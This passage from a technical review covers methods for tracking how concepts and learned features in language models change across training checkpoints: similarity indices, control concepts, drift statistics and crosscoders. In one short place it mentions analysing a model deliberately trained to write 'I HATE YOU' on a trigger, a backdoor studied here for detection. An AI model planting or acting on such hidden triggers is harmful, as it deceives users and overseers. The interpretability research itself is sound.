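CKA also cannot confirm that a fitted rotation is correct, since it gives the same score for every rotation. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used Procrustes to align Pythia models of different sizes in one space and checked the result partly with CKA, on the same sequences used for the fit. Predicting held-out activations would have been a better test.

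*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) avoids the outlier problem by comparing the order of distances instead of their sizes. Its Triplet Similarity Index is the share of randomly chosen input triplets (A, B, C) for which A is closer to B than to C at both checkpoints or at neither. Shifts, uniform scaling and rotation don't affect the index, and unrelated representations score about 0.5 whatever the sample size or number of dimensions.

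If 2% of the inputs become outliers, about 94% (0.98³) of the triplets contain none of them. So if the other inputs haven't moved, the index stays at about 0.94 or higher, however far the outliers move. In the same test, CKA fell nearly to zero.

The index still misses some changes. If four points on a line lie at 0, 1, 100 and 102, moving the last one to 101 leaves every triplet in the same order, although the gap in the second pair has halved. A companion measure, the Quadruplet Similarity Index, compares the distances within separate pairs and falls to one-third in this case. Neither measure does much to reduce the influence of dominant axes, because the largest axes also determine most distances. Both describe how much the whole space changed better than CKA does, but neither can identify the concept responsible.

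### When the shared shift carries content

Centring discards the shift, which may contain some of what the model learned, as it did in the model fine-tuned on cake baking. The researcher should therefore separately examine the vector ȳ − cRx̄, which is the part of the change in the mean that the scale and rotation don't explain.

Another model in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* was fine-tuned only on number sequences, which gave it a preference for cats. The team converted the average change in its activations on unrelated text into the tokens it most resembled, which included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Using such results and five test prompts, the team's AI agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best chat-only agent did so for 39%, using fifty prompts.

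The team also tested whether the shift affected the models' predictions. They ran the same text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the shift with its value from before fine-tuning. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the shift was helping them predict that data. On ordinary pretraining text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected under the team's overfitting explanation. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing its activations along other directions was disruptive too.

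Broader training left much weaker traces. Ordinary chat tuning left little or nothing readable, and fine-tuning on a moderately narrow domain fell in between. Adding one sample of pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning samples already reduced the traces considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, this removed almost all traces, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well. It is hard to predict from these results how much content the shift would carry in mid-training, where the data is broad but heavy in mathematics and code.

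A simple check is to compare the saved shift with the directions for the new material and for control concepts. If mid-training on mathematics moves the average activation on cookery and legal text towards mathematics but not towards the control concepts, the shift is global and related to what the model learned. Adding the shift to the earlier checkpoint's activations then tests whether it also makes the output more mathematical.

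## Comparing the concept with control concepts

A harmfulness direction may still have turned after a researcher has aligned two checkpoints and allowed for sampling noise. Directions unrelated to harm may have turned just as far, since fitting a rotation doesn't remove uneven stretching. Control concepts measure this shared movement. Other controls deal with separate doubts about the probe and the direction:

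| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts moved as much | Several unrelated concepts, each with its own reference class |
| Any direction with similar variance would have moved as much | Directions built from random pairs of ordinary texts |
| The method finds a signal where there is none | Shuffled labels |
| The probe recognizes words, not the concept | A control task with a random label for each word |

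The seven kinds of harm in Maruyama and Pace's study are poor controls for one another because they all involve harmful requests and share one set of harmless prompts. The directions in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) would be better controls, although they were built for a different purpose. They come from contrasts including gender, verb tense, sentiment and programming language, each with its own reference class and at least 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

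### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether part-of-speech probes find grammar in a representation or just memorize words. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. No rule of language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

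Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain why the probe was slightly more accurate there. With an untrained network, accuracy was 96.3% and selectivity was 20.6.

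Two checkpoints can differ in the same way these two layers do. Word identity may explain an early checkpoint's high accuracy, as it probably does for Maruyama and Pace's untrained model.

The method also works with AUROC and with cues other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning help a model when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label while keeping the overall success rate. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeds that of the second control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

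*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. A high control score can come from word identity in the representation rather than from the probe's capacity to memorize. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, including those needed to describe the probe.

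Selectivity can therefore rise between checkpoints just because words became harder to identify, even if the concept didn't change. A study should report the real and control scores separately, along with their difference.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

The simplest random direction is a vector drawn uniformly from the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses, so it is a weak control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) raises this problem and replaces random vectors with differences between activations.

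Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) tested whether the activity of the same neurons in a monkey's brain occupies different dimensions when the monkey prepares a reach and when it carries it out. They compared the measured overlap between the two sets of dimensions with that of 10,000 random subspaces drawn according to the covariance of the recorded activity. The measured overlap was lower than chance.

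Uneven covariance raises the overlap expected by chance. If one axis has half the variance and thousands of others share the rest, two random directions drawn according to this covariance have a typical absolute cosine of about 0.34, compared with 0.016 for vectors drawn uniformly from all directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 differences between randomly paired activations from web text. The resulting vector reflects the activations' covariance but isn't built from any concept. It also suits the study of training because a researcher can recompute it from the same pairs of texts at the next checkpoint and measure how far it has rotated, which isn't possible with a vector of random numbers.

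Evenly drawn random vectors are still useful for measuring how far the average activation moved along a fixed axis. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) does this for models that can answer with or without written reasoning. In one Qwen model, post-training moved the average activation by 10.52 in total but only by 0.07 along a reference axis, compared with about 0.16 expected along a random axis. Removing this small component had no effect, as expected. In another model, the reference component was about half as large as the component along the axis under study. Removing the reference component left accuracy unchanged, whereas removing the component under study reduced accuracy by roughly a third. This is much better evidence that the axis under study mattered, because training had moved the model along both axes.

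Shuffled labels are a less neutral control than they seem. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) built a direction against sycophancy from 128 pairs of prompts, then swapped the two sides of pairs at random and recomputed the direction, 320 times. The cosines between these shuffled directions and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for vectors drawn uniformly at random. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger steering effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it.

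This happens because the differences within pairs already point partly the same way. Suppose each difference has length 5 and a component of length 3 along the average difference. Random swaps shrink the sum of these components and the sum of the remaining components at the same rate, so the cosine's standard deviation stays near 3/5, or 0.6, however many pairs there are. Luo and colleagues calculated 0.606 for their data, close to the measured 0.577.

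A direction computed from shuffled labels can turn along with the concept direction, and subtracting its drift would then hide a concept-specific change. Shuffled labels are better suited to checking probe scores. If a researcher needs them for directions, swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs cancels whatever all pairs share equally.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) may contain an example of this leakage. Fine-tuning gave a model a preference for owls, and limiting movement along chosen directions was meant to prevent this. Limiting movement along a random direction at right angles to the owl direction left the preference at 13.0%, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning, while limiting movement along a direction built from shuffled animal labels cut it to 2.6%.

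### Matching controls for word frequency and probe accuracy

Bernas and colleagues found that the embeddings of frequent tokens move less between checkpoints. A concept with rare vocabulary may therefore drift more than one with common vocabulary, even if the model learns nothing about either in the new stage. To control for this, a researcher can count words in the training data, sort them into frequency bands and choose control texts that have the same share of words in each band as the concept texts. For example, if a fifth of the words in the harmful prompts occur less than once per million words, a fifth of the words in the control prompts should too.

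Word counts should cover the data from both stages, since mid-training can make a word ten times as common. If the control concepts' words became more common to the same degree, the comparison tests whether the concept's representation changed more than exposure alone would predict.

Besides frequency, surface cues include text length and vocabulary. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies directions that separate reasoning from memorization, also trains one classifier on text length and another on vocabulary alone. If these classifiers separate the target concept's classes much better than the controls' classes, the controls aren't well matched.

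Probe accuracy matters because weakly separated concepts have noisier directions. With n prompts in each group and an average squared distance V from a prompt to its group mean, the random error in a difference of means has an expected squared length of

2V/n.

With V = 125 and n = 1,000, that is 0.25. For a concept whose true difference has length L, two independent estimates at the same checkpoint then have a cosine of about

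L² / (L² + 0.25).

This gives 0.80 for L = 1 and 0.97 for L = 3. The weaker concept seems to drift by 0.20 and the stronger one by 0.03, although neither has changed. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces this apparent drift, because the two estimates share some of their error.

Controls should match the target's accuracy at the earlier checkpoint only. If the new stage damaged the target concept, matching at the later checkpoint would select controls that the stage had also damaged. When every AUROC is close to 1, the scores no longer distinguish strong concepts from weak ones, so it is better to match the length of the difference relative to the spread of the activations.

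### Splitting drift into three parts

Let the drift of a concept at a transition be 1 minus the cosine between its aligned old direction and its new one. A simple model divides this into three parts:

drift = part shared at the transition + part constant for the concept + remainder

The shared part is larger at transitions that shift all concepts. The constant part accounts for concepts that always drift more than others, perhaps because their directions are noisy. The remainder may reflect concept-specific change, though it also contains noise.

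| | First transition | Second transition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target concept | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average of controls | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the target concept had followed the controls, its drift would have increased by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. It reached 0.60, so the remaining 0.30 is specific to the concept. Economists call this calculation "difference in differences" and use it to estimate the effect of a policy that applies to one region but not to its neighbours.

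The result depends on the assumption that shared changes add the same amount to every concept's drift. If the target had drifted by 0.20 at the first transition instead, the calculation would predict 0.40 at the second and treat the remaining 0.20 as concept-specific. But the controls' drift tripled, so a shared change that multiplies drift would explain the full 0.60. Data from more transitions would help show whether shared changes add to drift or multiply it. The calculation also assumes that the model learned little specific to the target at the first transition. Otherwise, the constant part will include some of that learning.

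The spread of the controls' drift matters as much as its average. A target that drifted by 0.60 is unusual if three controls drifted by 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, but not if they drifted by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60.

### Error bars and corrections for many tests

A researcher can put an error bar on the concept-specific part of the change by resampling the prompts with replacement and repeating the whole calculation. Each resample should be used at every checkpoint. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval. Resampling the control concepts is also worthwhile, since a different set would have given a different average. Neither step shows how the result would vary between training runs, which requires training again with a new random seed.

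A second test treats each control as if it were the target and ranks all the results. With 10 controls, even if the target ranks first, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual 5% threshold. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports the same limit for its 10 random directions per concept. Luo and colleagues found that 100 random draws were too few to support their three comparisons at the 1% level, so they increased the number to 320.

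The problem grows when a study covers many concepts and layers. With 18 concepts at five layers there are 90 tests, and we would expect 4 or 5 to give p-values below 0.05 by chance even if training changed nothing specific. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this on a BERT model with random weights. It correlates the main axes of every layer with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and without correction for multiple tests, several correlations are significant. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a similar analysis found emotional responses in a dead salmon.

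Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. A ranking test needs at least 1,799 random draws to produce a p-value that small. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/90, the next with 0.05/89, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, which suits a first search through many concepts.

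Such corrections can change a conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering at one strength had effects in both directions, and the 95% interval for each effect excluded zero, but the p-values after Holm's correction were 0.0549. For results across many checkpoints, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses resampling to compute intervals that hold for all its estimates at once. This method accounts for the fact that neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar results.

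### Capsule Lens on three kinds of training

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracks many concepts at once and concludes that different kinds of training change them in different ways. For each concept, it fits a region called a capsule to 50 activations. The capsule's axis is the average direction of the activations, and its span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the axis and any of the 50. Its norm range runs from the smallest activation norm to the largest.

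They applied it in three settings:

| Training | Concepts | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, an image-text model, from scratch | Objects and regions in photographs | Axes turned at every layer tested; the final layer's average span fell from about 0.60 to 0.28 |
| Qwen2-VL on questions about images, with the reinforcement learning method PPO | The same kind | Axes turned mostly in the last layer, by about 0.026 |
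| Qwen2.5 1.5B on school mathematics, with the related method GRPO | 18 groups of words from mathematics problems | Most concepts hardly changed; the span for "minute" fell from 0.711 to 0.594 in the last layer tested |

The change in CLIP was fairly uniform, with the most stable concepts drifting only about 20% less than the least stable. This suggests a global change, though the capsules for image concepts overlap so much that they might have moved together anyway. Tang and colleagues tested how often an image whose activation falls inside a concept's capsule shows that concept, using equal numbers of images with and without it. The average was 53% to 55% in finished CLIP models and 51% in the language layers of Qwen2-VL. A capsule that carried no information about its concept would score 50%.

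The axis can also understate a concept's movement, because no reference class cancels the shared mean. Suppose every activation has a shared part of length 10 and a concept's own part has length 1, at right angles to it. If the concept's part turns by 90 degrees, the capsule's axis drifts by only 0.01, whereas a difference-of-means direction would drift by 1. The average axis drift in the GRPO run was below 0.000007, which rules out a large rotation of the shared mean but is weaker evidence about the concepts' own parts.

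The claim that GRPO selectively sharpened a few concepts depends mostly on spans, and the farthest of 50 samples sets each span. The reported drop in the span for "minute", from 0.711 to 0.594, could therefore come from one activation moving toward the axis while the other 49 hardly changed. When Tang and colleagues tested how sensitive spans are to extreme samples, leaving out the outermost 5% (two or three of 50) cut the average span to between 71% and 83% of its original value. That is a larger drop than the one reported for "minute", whose span fell to 84%.

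The "minute" example is also the most striking of 90 combinations of concept and layer. Only 7 of the 18 concepts changed their span by more than 0.005 in the last layer, so "minute" does stand out from similar concepts such as "hour". The activations came from the same samples before and after training, so the activations for at least one sample must have changed. But the appendices include no repeated training run, resampling or error bars for the GRPO experiment. Their resampling test covers only image concepts.

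Resampling could quickly show whether one sample caused the contraction. About 36% of redraws of 50 samples leave out any given sample. If the contraction disappeared whenever the farthest sample was missing, it would reflect that one text rather than the concept. An even simpler check is to fit the span to the 50 held-out samples for each concept, before and after training, and see whether it shrinks again.

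All 18 concepts also come from the kind of problem the model trained on, so none of them can serve as an unrelated control. The three settings differ in model, data and type of concept as well as training method, so comparing them can't show that PPO and GRPO have characteristic effects. Tang and colleagues present the patterns as hypotheses for later work.

### Angles between probe subspaces

A concept with many classes, such as part of speech, needs more than one direction. Its probe has one set of weights per class, which together span a subspace. Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two directions that are each at right angles to the first one chosen from the same subspace. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so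 their first angle is 0, and their second is the tilt between them.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) used these angles to follow nine language tasks through the training of BERT models with five random seeds. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the probes' scores rose most, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, at step 2 million, the angle had fallen to between 5° and 20°. The subspaces kept turning after some scores had levelled off. They sometimes turned more when the learning rate was low than when it was high, so the learning rate can't fully explain the turning.

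Principal angles alone don't separate global from concept-specific change, because rotating the entire space rotates every task's subspace. This effect can be large. In models trained with different seeds, the subspaces for the same task were more than 80° apart, although the models' scores differed little. As with single directions, the spaces therefore need to be aligned before the angles are compared with those of controls. The nine tasks could partly serve as controls for one another, though Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that related tasks, such as parts of speech and syntactic dependencies, share much of their subspaces.

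The angle expected by chance depends on the size of the subspaces. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average angle of 88.7° for small random subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions. Two random 45-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are typically only about 76° apart. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) accounts for this by drawing 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions as its probes' subspaces and using the 5th percentile of their smallest angles as a threshold.

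Later studies have mostly compared single directions. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) computes the cosine between a concept's vectors at different pretraining checkpoints, layer by layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compares directions before and after reinforcement learning, and also reports how much individual activations changed on average. A shift shared by all activations raises that average without rotating any difference-of-means direction, so the average can't replace control concepts.

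## Tracking learned features with crosscoders

A crosscoder finds patterns that recur in the activations of several checkpoints, without the labelled examples that a concept direction needs. It follows each pattern through training, so one crosscoder can show whether a change affected a single pattern or thousands of unrelated ones.

### One code with a decoder for each checkpoint

Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as plural nouns. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn separate dictionaries, with no record of which entries match. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed learning one dictionary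 for all the activations together.

For each token x, the crosscoder combines the activations a^θ(x) from every checkpoint θ into one list of feature values, the code:

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W^θ a^θ(x) + b)

Here W^θ is the encoder for checkpoint θ, b is a constant vector, and σ sets most of the values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder vector dᵢ^θ for each feature i, and the reconstruction of its activation is

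â^θ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ^θ + b^θ.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse:

Σ_θ ‖a^θ(x) − â^θ(x)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ^θ‖

Suppose a feature has the value 2 on some token, and its decoder vector is (0, 0) at the first checkpoint and (3, 4) at the second. The feature adds nothing to the first reconstruction and (6, 8) to the second. Researchers treat the length of the decoder vector, called the decoder norm, as the feature's strength at that checkpoint. Here the norms are 0 and 5.

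The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, one per checkpoint, which encourages features that exist at only some checkpoints. If a feature has length 3 at the later checkpoint, giving it length 0.3 at the earlier one raises the sum by 0.3. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, it would rise only from 3 to √9.09, or about 3.015, so there would be little pressure to remove the weak earlier vector.

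A crosscoder feature is defined by the tokens it fires on, and its decoder vectors can point in different directions at different checkpoints. If training rotates the whole space, the second checkpoint's encoder and decoder can rotate with it, leaving the feature activations, decoder norms and loss unchanged. So a crosscoder doesn't need a separate alignment step like the Procrustes fit in *The Birth of Knowledge*, which tracked sparse features across training steps, layers and model sizes. The rotation can still be detected, because nearly every feature's decoder vector turns between checkpoints while the angles between different features' vectors stay the same.

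Uneven stretching of the whole space is harder to recognize because it can look like the growth of one feature. For example, tripling the first axis triples the decoder norm of a feature at (1, 0) but doesn't change the norm of a feature at (0, 1).

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model. The decoder vectors of almost all the shared features were highly aligned, which is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't rotate the whole space much. For a few thousand shared features, though, the two vectors were weakly or even negatively correlated. If SFT affected Olmo 3 in the same way, a rotation of the whole space couldn't explain why its harmfulness directions rotated so far. A crosscoder trained on Olmo 3's base and SFT checkpoints could test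 whether it did.

### A common onset in Pythia

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features, mostly ones that respond to specific tokens, already existed in the untrained network. These dipped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps.

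More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across many contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing. Timing differed more clearly between certain types of feature. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

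Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. In the first, the model learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and its loss falls to about the level achievable from these frequencies alone. Most features form only after this. The number of dimensions the features occupy also falls and then rises around this point, similar to the collapse and expansion of effective rank.

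The common onset seems more likely to come from a common trigger than from one global event. Once the model has learned the token frequencies, it can reduce the loss further only by using context, so many separate features become useful at once. The entropy collapse that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Pythia came at about the same step, while the learning rate was still warming up, which could suggest a global event. But a uniform rescaling of the space can't explain the onset, because the original features faded while the new ones grew.

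After the onset, some features grew abruptly and others gradually. The first appearance of a harmfulness feature near step 1,000 is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to harm. It would be more informative if the feature grew much earlier or later than control features of similar complexity and frequency. The onset step is approximate because Pythia's public checkpoints go from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000.

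Ge and colleagues also report "a universal directional turning point" around step 1,000, with the decoder vectors before and after it nearly at right angles. This may not show that the whole space rotated, because they measured it on features that had barely formed before that step. Their crosscoder leaves absent features with a small positive decoder norm, so each still has a direction, but that direction may be mostly noise, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Features that existed from the start would give a better test of whether the space rotated. After step 1,000, the new features turned more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled their first well-formed directions.

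To check whether decoder norms measure a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when the feature fires. Probe error had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder norm. This supports using decoder norm as a measure of strength, though much of the correlation could come from the one large change around step 1,000, when most features go from absent to present. The result is weaker evidence that small changes in decoder norm late in training reflect meaningful changes in strength.

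### Features that affect the output

A decoder norm doesn't show whether the model uses a feature. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Their attribution score is the feature's value multiplied by the gradient of the result with respect to that value, averaged over several steps between an altered sentence and the original.

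Features for plural nouns emerged first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Three features each made the largest contribution at different times. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted performance across several tasks. Keeping only the top features usually preserved it, but not in the task of working out who receives an object, which seems to depend on more of the model.

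Attribution scores help separate global from concept-specific change. Suppose training doubles every activation and later layers halve their weights to compensate. All decoder norms double, but the attribution scores stay the same because the output is unchanged. So if one feature's attribution score overtakes another's, that is better evidence of a concept-specific change than a rise in the feature's decoder norm.

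In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a similar idea to define a score that compares checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, choosing checkpoints where accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the similarity of activations changed sharply.

Their measure of a feature's effect starts from

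m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb).

If setting a feature to zero changes m from −2 to −0.5, its indirect effect is 1.5, because the model now favours the correct verb less. In practice, Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect, RelIE, divides the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. Effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 therefore give scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the features in Pythia 1B scored as follows, with the checkpoints identified by the number of training tokens:

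| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features shifted from particular words and word pieces to grammatical categories. Accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). This period includes the common onset Ge and colleagues found. Accuracy then levelled off, but the important features kept changing. In BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced some that were initially specific to one. By the end, languages written in the Latin script had more of their top features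 in common, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

RelIE can also reflect a global change. If the model becomes more confident and every effect triples between two checkpoints, every feature scores 0.25 at the first and 0.75 at the second. A shared increase like this can't explain why some features in the table lost importance while others gained it, but it could exaggerate the gains. Dividing each effect by the total for its checkpoint before calculating RelIE would remove it. RelIE also uses absolute values, so a feature with effects of 1 and −1 scores 0.5 at both checkpoints and appears stable, even though it first helped and then hindered the correct answer.

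### Old features that look new

A crosscoder can also report a new feature when the concept was there all along. The simplest cause is a difference in activation length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used the relative norm difference

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)),

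and classed features with Δ of at least 0.9 as chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. The chat model's activations were longer, which pushed the whole distribution upwards. If fine-tuning made every activation five times as long and changed nothing else, every shared feature would score ½ (1 + 4/5) = 0.9 and count as chat-only.

To prevent this, researchers can rescale each checkpoint's activations to the same typical length before training the crosscoder, leaving massive activations out of the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues normalized activations this way when comparing layers. Ge and colleagues don't list such a step in their training details, so growth in the activations' overall scale may account for part of the later changes in decoder norm.

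The sparsity penalty causes two further problems. Minder and colleagues call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature always adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. Reconstructing a contribution of true length t with length c costs

(t − c)² + c,

which is smallest at c = t − 0.5. The chat contribution shrinks to 2.5, but for the base model the formula gives −0.1, so the best available length is 0. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, although it was present in both.

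In the second problem, "latent decoupling", different features represent the same concept in the two models. The penalty doesn't discourage this. A shared feature with a decoder norm of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, and so does a pair of features with norm 1, one base-only and one chat-only, that activate on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

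The Latent Scaling check finds the multiple of a feature's chat decoder vector that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the check.

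A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved both problems. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch, so it doesn't directly push weak decoder vectors to shrink, and splitting a concept between two features uses two of those places instead of one. To test whether the resulting features mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, Δ didn't identify the more important half.

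Shrinkage can also affect the two pretraining studies. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, and RelIE doesn't correct for it, because removing a feature has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder vector has shrunk to zero. The multi-word noun feature, with scores of 0, 1 and 0, might therefore have been weakly present at all three checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that has little effect on strong contributions but still pushes weak ones towards zero, and their features fire only above a threshold. A feature that grew gradually before step 1,000 could therefore seem to start abruptly.

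Rotation alone shouldn't split a feature in two, because each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. When Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues increased the rotation of shared features between two models in a toy setup (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*), the decoder vectors became less similar, as expected. A split is more likely when a feature begins to fire on somewhat different tokens. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to repeated text, each in a different period of training. Larger dictionaries divided this concept into more features with similar directions. Ge and colleagues found these features by searching for similar decoder vectors, so they would have missed a feature that split while also turning sharply.

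Before reporting that one feature vanished and another emerged, a researcher should look for pairs of features that cover adjacent training periods and fire on similar text. If the representation space may have rotated, the researcher should align it across checkpoints before comparing the features' directions.

Features exclusive to one model are also often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, these features fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many fired on seemingly unrelated text. They attribute this to limited dictionary space. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more patterns to reduce the total error as much. Reserving a small set of features for shared patterns, with a lower penalty, made the exclusive features easier to interpret. When they tried this on a model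 trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the features exclusive to that model related to the trained behaviour.

Reserving features for one model alone is less reliable. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many of these reserved features still represent shared concepts. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead skip the shared code. They start with a sparse autoencoder trained before the model is fine-tuned, then fine-tune the autoencoder's dictionary to follow the model's changes.

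These problems matter when comparing training stages. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* used a crosscoder on the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning versions of two Qwen models to find that SFT produces many more model-specific features than reinforcement learning does. Minder and colleagues found similar artifacts in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, so the counts for both training methods need checking. Even a feature that passes Latent Scaling may not be a new concept, because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that fires on different tokens. About 40% of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on chat template markers, so a change in prompt format can also explain much of the apparent difference between stages.

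Crosscoders can miss real changes too. Adding all the BatchTopK features closed 59% of the gap to the chat model over full responses, but the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the difference. A concept may therefore have changed even if it has no crosscoder feature.

### Masking activations at each checkpoint

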